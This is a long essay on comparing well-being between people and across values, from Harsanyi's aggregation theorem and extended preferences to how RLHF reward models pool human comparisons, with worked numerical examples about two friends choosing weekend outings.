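The gathering is a compromise, with a noise level halfway between the cabin's and the party's, so the music is too quiet for dancing and too loud for reading. Ana's scores for the cabin and the party average 5, and so do Ben's, yet the gathering gives each of them only 3. Averaging the things that make people happy therefore doesn't average their happiness. If Ana and Ben wanted to spend every weekend together and cater to both tastes, they would do better to alternate between the cabin and the party, which would give them an average combined score of 10 per weekend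 instead of 6.

### What a total requires of the scale

Separate weekends are the best option however we compare Ana's well-being with Ben's, since each of them gets their favourite outing. Choosing a shared weekend is harder. If we drop the common scale and score each person's worse shared outing 0 and their better one 1, the cabin scores 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, the party scores 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and the two outings tie.

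The stretching tripled the value of Ben's points relative to Ana's, because his scores for the two outings were 2 points apart and hers were 6. If each of Ben's points counts for *w* of Ana's, the cabin is worth 8 + 4*w* and the party 2 + 6*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 3, and the party has the higher total only when *w* is greater than 3. A rough comparison may therefore be enough. Anyone confident that Ben's points were worth between half and twice as much as Ana's could choose the cabin.

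The stretched scales give Ana and Ben equal influence, which might seem fairer, but they also give a slight preference as much weight as an overwhelming one. If Ben barely noticed the difference between the outings and Ana had a panic attack at every party, the stretched scores would still tie. Stretched scales may therefore be acceptable for a vote, but they can't measure total happiness.

In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) separates comparisons of differences in well-being from comparisons of levels. He explains that adding up well-being requires comparable differences, so that a gain of one point means the same for everyone, but not comparable levels. If we add 6 to all of Ana's scores, the totals for the two shared outings become 18 for the cabin and 14 for the party, and the cabin is still ahead by 4. Levels matter if we want to make the worst-off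 person as well off as possible, as in one version of Rawls's theory of justice. On the original scores, the worse-off person has 4 at the cabin and 2 at the party, so this rule favours the cabin. After we add 6 to Ana's scores, the worse-off person has 4 at the cabin and 6 at the party, so the rule favours the party.

It would be hard to do without such comparisons. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of a man who donates $5 so that a child in a malarial region can have a mosquito net. He believes the money matters much less to him than the net does to the child, and a theory on which there is no fact about this is implausible.

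Greaves and Lederman think that a hedonist could base comparisons of people's well-being on similarities between their brain states. Multiple realisability makes this less promising. If Ana's happiness and Ben's consist in very different conditions, similarities between their brains can't make a happiness level of 8 the same amount for both of them.

Another suggestion is to count the smallest changes in happiness that a person can notice. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses this idea, which comes from the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth, to defend comparisons between people. The method doesn't require the same brain condition in everyone. If Ana could distinguish 60 steps between her worse outing and her better one, and Ben could distinguish 20, the ratio would match the 6 points and 2 points on the common scale. But the method assumes that every noticeable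 step is equally large. If Ana is just better at noticing changes in her feelings, it would exaggerate how much she gains.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Even if we can measure everyone's well-being on a common scale, we still need a reason to add it up. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, is the best-known attempt to derive addition from weaker assumptions. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory if it meets certain consistency conditions. We can then give every outcome a number, its utility, so that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.

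Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes. Its premises are:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies expected utility theory.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies it too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

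It follows that the overall ranking goes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities. For two people, the sum is

W = *a*·u(Ana) + *b*·u(Ben),

where *a* and *b* are positive. Roughly, the third premise makes the overall value of a lottery depend only on how good it is for each person, because two lotteries that are equally good for everyone must be equally good overall. The first two premises make both the overall value and the individual values averages over outcomes. The only way for the overall value to depend on the individual values and still average in the same way is to be a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant.

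The theorem does not tell us what *a* and *b* are, because lotteries fix only the ratios between the differences in a person's own scores. They leave the unit and the zero point open. If Ana's utilities are 8 for the cabin, 3 for the gathering and 2 for the party, the gathering is exactly as good for her as a lottery with one chance in six of the cabin and five in six of the party. Utilities of 80, 30 and 20 would fit the same fact, and so would 108, 103 and 102. We can also triple all of Ben's utilities without changing how any lottery ranks for him, and the shared outings then tie at 20 each. Equal weights on the old numbers and equal weights on the new ones both satisfy the three premises, but they are different theories of what is best overall, and we need a comparison between Ana and Ben to choose one.

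Greaves distinguishes this gap from another, which Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised against Harsanyi. Utilities based on lotteries might not measure well-being even within one life. Suppose that for both Ana and Ben, a guaranteed happiness of 4 is as good as an even chance of 9 or 1. The square roots of these numbers, 2, 3 and 1, would work as utilities. An outing that gave one of them 9 and the other 1 would have a total happiness of 10, while an outing that gave each of them 4 would have a total of 8. But both outings would have a total utility of 4. So proving something about sums of utilities does not by itself prove the same thing about sums of happiness.

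In reply, Greaves argues that words such as "well-being" did not refer to a precise quantity before decision theory gave them one, so Harsanyi was free to make them precise through lotteries. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her reply seems convincing if well-being consists in satisfied preferences, which have no obvious unit of their own. It is less convincing if pleasure has an intensity that we could in principle measure without asking anyone about lotteries, because a hedonist could then ask whether Harsanyi had added up that intensity.

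Some critics reject the premises. If Ana and Ben both want the one free bed at the cabin, and it would be equally good overall for either to have it, the first premise implies that tossing a coin for the bed is no better than handing it to Ana, but many people think the toss is fairer. Greaves also reports Mongin and d'Aspremont's objection that the third premise requires deferring to people's beliefs about facts as well as to their tastes. If Ana and Ben both back a plan only because each has misjudged the weather, their agreement is a poor reason to think the plan is good.

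### Rankings of whole lives

Economists who distrust scales of happiness may want to work from rankings alone. Suppose a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, for a finite group with at least three options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the rule cannot meet all three of these conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it gives no single person the power to decide every ranking. Anyone who has only rankings must therefore give up one of these conditions, accept group rankings that are sometimes inconsistent, or limit the sets of individual rankings that the rule covers.

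Harsanyi looked for more information in what philosophers and economists call extended preferences. Besides preferring the cabin to the party, Ana may have a preference between being Ana at the cabin, with Ana's tastes, and being Ben at the party, with Ben's tastes. If everyone fundamentally shared one ranking of such lives, it would show who was better off than whom. If they also ranked lotteries over those lives the same way, the lotteries would provide a common unit of well-being.

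Harsanyi thought that people's apparent disagreement about which lives they would rather lead was superficial. As Greaves and Lederman reconstruct his argument, people's preferences differ because their genes and histories differ. If two people disagree about whether a life of adventure is better than a quiet life, they do so because the descriptions of the lives leave something out. If the first description also included a taste for adventure and whatever produced it, and the second a taste for quiet and whatever produced that, the two people should rank the lives the same way.

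Harsanyi's dictionary entry puts this as an equation. The utility that person *i* gets from resources A is V(A, Rᵢ), where Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that distinguish *i* from other people. Since R accounts for every difference between people, V is the same for everyone. Harsanyi admitted that we know little about the psychological laws behind V, and that we will often make mistakes about people whose culture is unlike ours. He also doubted that he could ever tell whether the admirers of some esoteric abstract art enjoyed it greatly or were deceiving themselves.

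### Broome's objection

The argument fails, according to Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, because it confuses what makes people have their preferences with what the preferences are about. He imagines someone whose preferences between comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, change with age, *t*. One function that represents them is

U = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

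If we take logarithms to base 10 and set comfort at 100 and excitement at 10, U is 1.25 at the age of 25 and 1.5 at the age of 50. It looks as though the person likes getting older. But dividing U by *t*/100 gives another function,

V = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*,

which ranks combinations of comfort and excitement in the same way at every age. V is 5 at the age of 25 and 3 at 50. The two functions represent the same preferences, and one rises with age while the other falls, so neither can show what the person thinks of growing old. Age is a cause of these preferences and not one of their objects.

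Harsanyi's universal function has the same limitation. One function may well describe how every kind of upbringing produces every kind of preference, but it then contains a separate ranking of lives for each upbringing, not one ranking that everyone shares. Broome, for example, would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and pay, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values and pay, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Learning what caused the other's preference would not change either person's own. Likewise, Ana may know why Ben loves parties and still not want to be someone who loves them.

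The objection defeats the argument from causes, but Harsanyi's equation can be read another way. V could represent how much satisfaction a person with given characteristics actually gets, rather than anybody's ranking of lives. Greaves and Lederman note that Harsanyi sometimes wrote as if he meant this. Such a universal law would be useful to a hedonist. But to discover it, psychologists would need to measure different people's satisfaction on the same scale, so the law could not give the scale its meaning.

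### Sympathy in place of empathy

Harsanyi asked people to imagine being in someone else's position. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, finds two faults in this. First, some features of a person are impossible for anyone else to have. Adler imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, comparing the lives of Cleopatra and Shakespeare. If she could not have been born in any other era, she is comparing two impossibilities. Second, a preference between lives may have nothing to do with well-being. A perfectly impartial person might not care whether she was the one who earned $20,000 or the one who earned $100,000 in the same society, since the society would be the same either way. Her indifference would not show that the two are equally well off.

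Adler's alternative relies on sympathy, which is concern for another person rather than an attempt to become them. A spectator compares two possible lives for Ana by caring only about Ana and asking which outcome he prefers. He can't compare Ana's life with Ben's this way, because he would have to care only about Ana and only about Ben at the same time. Adler therefore asks him to judge directly which of them is better off. One life ranks at least as high as another if every spectator judges it at least as good. If some spectators judge the first life better and others judge the second better, neither ranks above the other.

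This avoids both faults, but it looks circular because it explains well-being partly in terms of people's judgements about well-being. Adler compares it with the view that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers, which mentions redness twice but is still informative. The comparison depends on how much observers agree. People rarely disagree about whether a tomato is red, but they might well disagree about whether Ana is better off at the cabin than Ben is at the party. Adler's unanimity rule would then give no answer, and with many spectators it might seldom give one. He suggests this may be the right result when informed people disagree, but he leaves room for a less demanding rule.

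### Greaves and Lederman's assessment

Greaves and Lederman think the first fault that Adler finds is not serious, because people can want what they know to be impossible for them. Someone who knows she will stay ill can prefer to be well, and Ana can likewise prefer being Ben to being Ana without forgetting who she is. Greaves and Lederman also point out that Adler's judgements about who is better off are beliefs. Comparisons that rest on beliefs do not help a theory on which well-being consists in satisfied preferences, but this is not an objection for someone who holds another theory of well-being.

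They have a different argument against extended preferences. Imagine two states of the world, 1 and 2. Ana would rather live her own life in state 1 than in state 2, and so would Ben. But everyone, including Ana and Ben, would rather be Ana in state 2 than Ben in state 1, and would rather be Ben in state 2 than Ana in state 1. If we respect each person's preferences about his or her own life, and also respect unanimous preferences, then:

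- Ana in 1 is better off than Ana in 2;
- Ana in 2 is better off than Ben in 1;
- Ben in 1 is better off than Ben in 2;
- Ben in 2 is better off than Ana in 1.

This forms a cycle, which is impossible. Harsanyi's defenders can avoid it only if rational people must rank another person's options as that person does. Greaves and Lederman then offer three ways to develop the theory, each with a drawback.

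The circle remains possible if the defender keeps an ordinary idea of rationality, on which people have consistent preferences and know the relevant facts. An academic who thinks little of bankers' values might prefer, even if she had those values herself, to be an academic whose preferences were frustrated. She could prefer this without being inconsistent or wrong about the facts. Extended preferences can therefore conflict with the idea that satisfying people's own preferences is what makes them better off.

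Alternatively, rationality might require people to prefer one life to another whenever the first is in fact at least as good. This avoids the circle, but it also makes two lives incomparable whenever two rational people strictly disagree about them. In a country of several million people, a single person who thought education made life worse could prevent a more educated life from being better than an otherwise identical one.

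Or rational preferences might have to match the facts about well-being completely. Everyone would then agree, as Harsanyi hoped. But the account would be circular, because preferences would be rational because they matched the facts about well-being, and those facts would hold because of rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic.

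The argument is a strong one against basing comparisons on extended preferences alone, but it does not show that comparisons are impossible. Greaves and Lederman mention two other approaches. One treats the strength of desires as a basic fact that we can compare between people, as when we say that one child wants an ice cream more than another does. The other uses the structure of each person's ranking, for example by giving the lowest option 1 point, the next 2, and so on. If Ana ranks three shared outings in the order cabin, gathering, party, and Ben ranks them party, cabin, gathering, then the cabin beats the party by 5 points to 4. If nobody had thought of the gathering, however, the cabin and the party would tie at 3 points each, although Ana and Ben would be exactly as happy at each outing as before.

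This sensitivity to other options violates one of Arrow's conditions. Anyone who tries to combine differing extended preferences into one ranking faces a similar problem. In their companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the same condition.

### The same goods and the same score

People also differ in what they can do with the same goods. Sen pointed out that a person with a disability may need more income than others to reach the same standard of living, and that a bicycle doesn't help someone who can't ride it. He described these as differences in how people convert goods into well-being.

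Differences in how people convert money into happiness are a problem both for equal shares and for totals. Suppose we have £125 to divide between Chloe and Dan. Chloe has a disability that makes everything she does more expensive, so her happiness equals the square root of the pounds she receives, while Dan's equals twice the square root of his.

| | Chloe | Dan | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
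| Equal money | £62.50, happiness 7.9 | £62.50, happiness 15.8 | 23.7 |
| Highest total | £25, happiness 5 | £100, happiness 20 | 25 |
| Equal happiness | £100, happiness 10 | £25, happiness 10 | 20 |

The highest total requires giving Chloe the least money, because a pound does more for Dan. Sen used cases like this against utilitarianism. He also distrusted happiness as a guide, since people in lasting hardship may learn to be content with very little. He preferred to ask what people are able to do and be. None of this implies that Chloe's happiness consists in something different from Dan's. Hers takes more money to produce, which is a difference in causes and not in realisers.

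In practice, the scores come from surveys, and two people who both answer 8 may mean different things by it. In a 2023 working paper, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues tested this with questions designed to have the same correct answer for everyone, so that any pattern in the answers would come from how people use a scale. They found that scale use differed substantially between respondents and was related to demographic characteristics, and that correcting for these differences changed some standard results about well-being. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang had also questioned in 2019 whether the steps on a scale are equally large. If everyone in one town answers 5, while half of another town answers 2 and the other half 7, the first town has the higher average score, by 5 to 4.5. But if happiness grew with the square of the reported number, the second town would have the higher average happiness,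 by 26.5 to 25.

However, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that people's ratings of their jobs, homes and relationships predict whether they later leave them, and that the relation is close to a straight line. The ratings are therefore informative, at least on average. This is compatible with the earlier findings, since a score can predict behaviour across thousands of people and still mislead when comparing two. Calibration questions can also correct only for differences in how people use numbers. Even if Ana and Ben used the scale identically when judging something they could both see, an 8 for calm and an 8 for exhilaration might not be the same amount of happiness.

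### When each option is a list of amounts

So far, each person has had one score, but that may not be enough if foundational pluralism is true. Suppose enjoyment and friendship are both basic goods, and consider four weekends for just one person, Ana. The numbers are again illustrative.

| | Enjoyment | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin alone | 8 | 1 |
| Cabin, with Ben to lunch | 8 | 4 |
| Party | 2 | 6 |
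| Half-loud gathering | 3 | 7 |

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Dominance lets us rank two of the six pairs without knowing how the two goods compare. Lunch with Ben is better than the cabin alone, because it brings as much enjoyment and more friendship. The gathering is better than the party, because it brings more of both. In the other four pairs, each option has more of one good and less of the other, so neither dominates.

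Weights would rank the remaining pairs. If a unit of friendship is worth one unit of enjoyment, lunch scores 12 and the gathering 10. If it is worth two, lunch scores 16 and the gathering 17. But exact weights are often unnecessary. Suppose we know only that a unit of friendship is worth between 1 and 1.5 units of enjoyment. Lunch then beats both the gathering and the party at every weight in that range, and the gathering beats the cabin alone. Only the cabin alone and the party remain unranked, since the cabin wins by 9 to 8 at the lowest weight and the party by 11 to 9.5 at the highest. An unranked pair may still be comparable, because there may be a correct weight that we don't know.

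Sen defended this way of thinking in "Plural Utility", from the early 1980s. He argued that utility could be a list of things rather than a single quantity. Such lists, he said, can be partially ranked by dominance, and further judgements about weights can extend the ranking. His approach suits people who are sure about some comparisons but not others, and doesn't force them to invent a number.

Listing separate amounts of well-being does not by itself establish foundational pluralism. A hedonist who can't compare calm with exhilaration might list them separately, even though she thinks both are good only because they are pleasant. A single total wouldn't establish monism either, since a pluralist who knows the exact weights of enjoyment and friendship can add them up.

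### Several values and several people

Lunch at the cabin and the party have the same numbers for Ana's two goods as the cabin and the party had for the two friends, 8 and 4 against 2 and 6. The weights also work the same way, with a tie when the second column counts three times as much as the first. But having several people is different from having several values, because either can occur without the other. Ana and Ben may both care only about happiness, and sharing a weekend will still bring them into conflict. Ana, alone on a desert island, could still have to choose between enjoyment and understanding.

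The two kinds of conflict also call for different justifications. When Ana gives up enjoyment for friendship, she both loses and gains. When she gives up the cabin so that Ben can have his party, she loses and he gains, and it is not obvious that his gain, however large, makes up for her loss. Critics of utilitarianism often object that it treats a group of people as if they were one person. A hedonist may accept this objection and look for a rule that gives priority to whoever is worse off. Her theory of distribution would then be more complicated, but happiness would still be its only basic good.

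With several people and several values, we need a table with a row for each person and a column for each value. It may matter whether we add up the rows or the columns first. Suppose one plan gives Ana 10 units of enjoyment and Ben 10 units of friendship, and another gives Ana the friendship and Ben the enjoyment. Both plans contain 10 units of each good, so if each good has the same weight in both lives, and we count both people equally, the plans are equally good. But suppose enjoyment counts double in Ana's life and friendship counts double in Ben's. The first plan is then worth 20 + 20 = 40, and the second 10 + 10 = 20. A government that recorded only the national totals of enjoyment and friendship could not tell the plans apart.

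Eden Lin, who thinks that the same goods have the same value in everyone's life, would reject those unequal weights. He could still allow that Ana gets more enjoyment from quiet and Ben gets more from company, and count this as a difference in the amount of enjoyment rather than in its weight. A pluralist who accepts the unequal weights has to explain what makes them correct. If the explanation is only that Ana cares more about enjoyment and Ben about friendship, the pluralist's view becomes somewhat closer to the desire theory.

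## Learning what people value from their choices

An economist who knows only how Ana and Ben spend their weekends might try to work out what each of them values. She could start from the happiness figures used above, on which the cabin gives Ana 8 and Ben 4, and the party gives Ana 2 and Ben 6, and assume that each of them prefers whatever makes him or her happier. Her colleague thinks that quiet and company are both basic values. In his model, the cabin offers one unit of quiet, the party offers one unit of company, and Ana and Ben weight the two values differently. If *q* is the amount of quiet and *c* the amount of company, their utilities are

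U(Ana) = 8*q* + 2*c* and U(Ben) = 4*q* + 6*c*.

The cabin is then worth 8 to Ana and 4 to Ben, and the party is worth 2 to Ana and 6 to Ben. The happiness model assigns the same numbers, so both models predict the same choices between these outings and between lotteries over them. But in the happiness model Ana and Ben share one basic value and differ in what brings it about, while in the colleague's model they give different weights to two basic values.

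The colleague can account for the half-loud gathering, which gives Ana and Ben a happiness of 3 each. If it offered half a unit of quiet and half a unit of company, his formulas would give 5 for both. But he can say that it provides only 0.3 units of each value, and the formulas then give 3. He can fit any outing this way. If it gives Ana a happiness of *x* and Ben a happiness of *y*, he sets *q* = (6*x* − 2*y*)/40 and *c* = (8*y* − 4*x*)/40. Some of the results are strange. For example, an outing that gave Ana 10 and Ben 1 would need to offer −0.8 units of company. But to rule out such figures, the economist would need to measure quiet and company separately, and she can't learn how to do that from choices alone.

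### A case that breaks the link

The models agree because quiet and happiness go together in Ana's life. They would make different predictions if the party made Ana as happy as the cabin does. According to the happiness model, she would be indifferent, since both outings would be worth 8 to her. According to the colleague's model, she would still prefer the cabin, since it would still be worth 8 to her and the party 2.

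If Ana says she would still prefer the cabin, happiness is not all she cares about. That does not make her a foundational pluralist, since a desire theorist could give the same answer and remain a monist. Ana may also have failed to imagine the case properly, as people may with the experience machine. If she says she would be indifferent, quiet is probably not a basic value for her, but friendship or knowledge still could be.

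Real life sometimes provides a rough version of the test. Suppose Ana takes up dancing and, a year later, enjoys parties as much as the cabin. If she still went to the cabin as often as before, the happiness model would need another explanation, such as habit. But the economist would have to ask Ana to know that her enjoyment had changed, because the test needs information about happiness that doesn't come from her choices.

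### Shared tastes and different skills

Gary Becker and George Stigler (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists should explain differences in behaviour without appealing to differences in taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, stable over time and the same for everyone. In their theory, people use market goods, along with time and skill, to produce the things they ultimately want, such as the appreciation of music. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more appreciation from an hour of it, so she listens more even though her tastes stay the same.

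The theory resembles the happiness model when applied to the two friends. Ana has spent years learning to be good company for herself, so she gets more from an hour of quiet than Ben does, who has spent those years talking to strangers. But Becker and Stigler's view that people share the same tastes is compatible with there being one basic value or several.

Critics complain that this approach can be made to fit any behaviour. If Ben still disliked the cabin after a year of practice, an economist could always say that he lacked some other skill that she hadn't measured. Becker and Stigler accepted that their thesis could not be proved directly and defended it by how much behaviour it explained. They also thought that appeals to differences in taste were too easy, since we can explain any choice by saying that the person must have liked it. Both complaints are fair, and measuring practice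 independently addresses both. An economist who does this can predict that people with more practice will choose an activity more often, and her prediction can turn out to be false. Without such a measurement, she can't tell whether Ben is bad at quiet or cares less about it, because both descriptions fit the number 4.

### Asking about happiness and choice separately

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues (2012) took a more direct approach and asked people the two questions in their paper's title, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* They described pairs of options to 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. In one scenario, one job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 but allowed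 only six. Respondents predicted which option would give them more happiness, or a similar kind of subjective well-being, and which they would choose.

The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues found systematic differences in the remaining 17 per cent, which suggests that these were not only slips. People with the same predictions about their own well-being still chose differently depending on which option they expected to bring a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, more happiness for their families or higher social status.

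This is good evidence against the assumption that people choose only what they expect to make them happiest, but weaker evidence that several things are basically good for them. Someone who takes the better-paid job for her children's sake may think that it makes her own life worse. A sense of purpose might also be a part of happiness that the survey's happiness question missed. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may try to answer two similar questions in a row consistently, which would make the 83 per cent too high.

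### People who choose badly

Both of the economist's models assume that Ana chooses well by her own standards. People forget things, put things off and misjudge what they will enjoy, so a method for inferring values from behaviour has to estimate how people choose as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They call the process that turns a person's wants into actions a planner. For any set of wants, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour we observe.

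Suppose we can predict everything Ana will ever do. Three of the explanations that fit perfectly are:

- Ana wants nothing, and simply acts in this way.
- Ana wants to perform exactly these actions, and at each moment she does what she most wants.
- Ana wants to avoid exactly these actions, and at each moment she does what she least wants.

Preferring the simplest explanation would not lead us to the realistic one, in which Ana loves quiet but tends to overestimate how much work she can do at the cabin. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. The three explanations above contain little else, so they are about as short as possible. The realistic explanation is longer because it also describes her mistakes. Reversing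 both the wants and the planner in it adds almost nothing to its length, so an explanation in which Ana hates quiet and is systematically bad at avoiding it is nearly as simple.

The argument depends on the programming language being reasonable, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of that. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we rule out the possibility that Ana is trying to have a miserable weekend by making assumptions about people, such as that they are fairly good at getting what they want, and that we could not have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. Relying on what people say about themselves does not avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. If Ana tells us that she would still prefer the cabin, we need to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

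With these ordinary assumptions, we can reject the perverse explanations but can't choose between the happiness model and the model with two basic values, because Ana is sensible and gets what she wants in both.

### One reward model for everyone

Companies that train chatbots infer preferences from choices on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward model, which gives each output a score, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs with high scores. The usual method assumes that the probability of someone preferring output A to output B is

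P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)),

where u is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal, each output should win half the time, and a larger gap makes the result more predictable. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable.

The comparisons usually come from many people, and the reward model does not account for who made each one. Suppose two outputs affect people's happiness as follows, on a common scale.

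| | 60% of people | 40% of people | Mean happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Output B | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |

If everyone always picks the output that makes them happier, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The fitted score for A is then higher than B's by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41, and training pushes the chatbot towards A. Yet mean happiness would be much higher with B. The comparisons record which output each person prefers but not by how much, and the majority are only 1 point happier with A, while the minority are 8 points happier with B.

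Noisy choices can change the result. Suppose that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own happiness as u. People in the majority then pick A only 73 per cent of the time, because the two outputs are almost equally good for them, while people in the minority almost never pick it. A wins about 44 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks B first. If people chose more consistently, with each happiness score doubled in the formula, A would win about 53 per cent and rank first again. A overtakes B at a multiplier of about 1.6.

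Mistakes help us learn how much people care only because people make more of them when they have less at stake. If tiredness made everybody press the wrong button a tenth of the time, A would win 58 per cent of the comparisons, and we could not use the mistakes to learn how much anyone cared.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out in general what a reward model learns from pooled comparisons. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't available to the reward model, such as the identity of the person comparing. In their example, a company trains a chatbot on feedback from high-school students applying to college. Most of the students come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income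 students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users but a serious loss for the students who need the grant.

Their theorem shows that a reward model fitted in the usual way, with unlimited data and every pair of outputs equally likely to come up, ranks outputs by their Borda count. This is the average probability that people prefer an output to the alternatives, and it is named after a voting rule. We can add an output C that gives 2 to each person in the majority and 4 to each person in the minority, again assuming that nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so it averages 60 per cent. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so it averages 70 per cent. C averages 20 per cent. The reward model now ranks B first, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed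 and nobody likes C best. Arrow's conditions rule out this sensitivity to other options.

Pooling also gives people a reason to lie. If everyone in the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and C's would rise to 50. A would then be first again, as the majority wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that incentives to misreport are a general feature of this kind of training.

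Hidden context can also be the question a rater was answering. Anthropic published a set of comparisons that combines judgements about which response was more helpful with judgements about which was less harmful. Mathematically, two people who each care about one thing are equivalent to one person who cares about both, so we can't use a reward model trained on pooled comparisons to tell whether disagreement in the data comes from several people or several values. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each output instead of one score. On the Anthropic data, the range widened where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Choosing cautiously, by giving more weight to the low end of the range, also greatly reduced how often the reward model gave the higher score to responses that complied with users' attempts to get round the chatbot's safeguards.

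### Personal weights, worst cases and strength of preference

Later work has tried to recover some of what pooling loses. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, André Barreto and colleagues (2025) use one set of features for everyone but learn separate weights for each person. A person's score for an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. Once the features are in place, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. In their experiments with language models, this method did better than a single shared reward model when people disagreed a good deal.

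The formula has the same form as the model with quiet and company as basic values. This does not show that there are several basic values, since a hedonist can again read the weights as measuring how much happiness each feature causes. Personal weights also do not determine which output to choose when one output has to serve everyone. For that, we need to know how Ana's units compare with Ben's, which Harsanyi's theorem left open.

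In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang (2025) study how bad the results of pooling can get. They define distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. In the example with two outputs and perfectly consistent people, the ratio is 6.6/4.0, or 1.65. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a number β for how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. A method based on game theory achieves the best possible guarantee, a distortion of roughly β/2. For standard RLHF, the worst case is at least about β. When training also has to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as it usually does, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without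 limit. These worst cases do not measure how much ordinary users lose, but they show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, address strength of preference directly. They start from direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and uses a single fixed number for how sharply choices respond to differences in reward. They replace that number with a distribution learned from the data. They tested this on three sets of comparisons and two small open models, and report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance on one of the models. On a dataset designed to include people with different values, the method also improved the average result across groups when every group counted equally.

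The method would not reverse the ranking of A and B in the example. If perfectly consistent people choose A 60 per cent of the time, and sensitivity is always positive, the method must give A a higher score to fit the data, whatever the distribution. The sensitivity it learns also need not measure how much people care, because comparing the outputs carelessly and having little at stake both look like weak preferences.

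### Whether one score presupposes one value

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 79 per cent did not define or describe values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 87 per cent relied on maximising utility. They conclude that anyone who optimises for preferences in this way is committed to believing that values are, among other things, "monist".

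This does not follow, since a pluralist who knows the weights can also give each option a single score, as the economist's colleague did with 8*q* + 2*c*. The review's data suggest that many of the papers leave open whether one value or several lie behind the scores. Two annotators read each paper. They agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether it was monist, pluralist or "not applicable", but 84 per cent of the time on whether it used utility maximisation. If using a utility function made a paper monist, the annotators should have found the first question as easy as the second.

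Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically, in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, that a single reward flattens values because a high score on one dimension can make up for a serious failure on another. They also point out that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose one response rates 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a second rates 0 and 10, and a third rates 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the third response always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights will select the third.

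But this problem comes from the weighted sum, not from having a single score. If each response's score were the lower of its two ratings, the third response would win with 4 against 0. A developer could also give every unsafe response a lower score than every safe one. Bao, Huang and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that a single score hides the trade-offs behind it. Nobody can tell from a score of 7 whether a response is fairly helpful and fairly safe, or very helpful and somewhat dangerous. That is a reason to report the ratings separately, even if helpfulness and safety matter only because they affect people's happiness.

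### Whether incommensurability rules out a utility function

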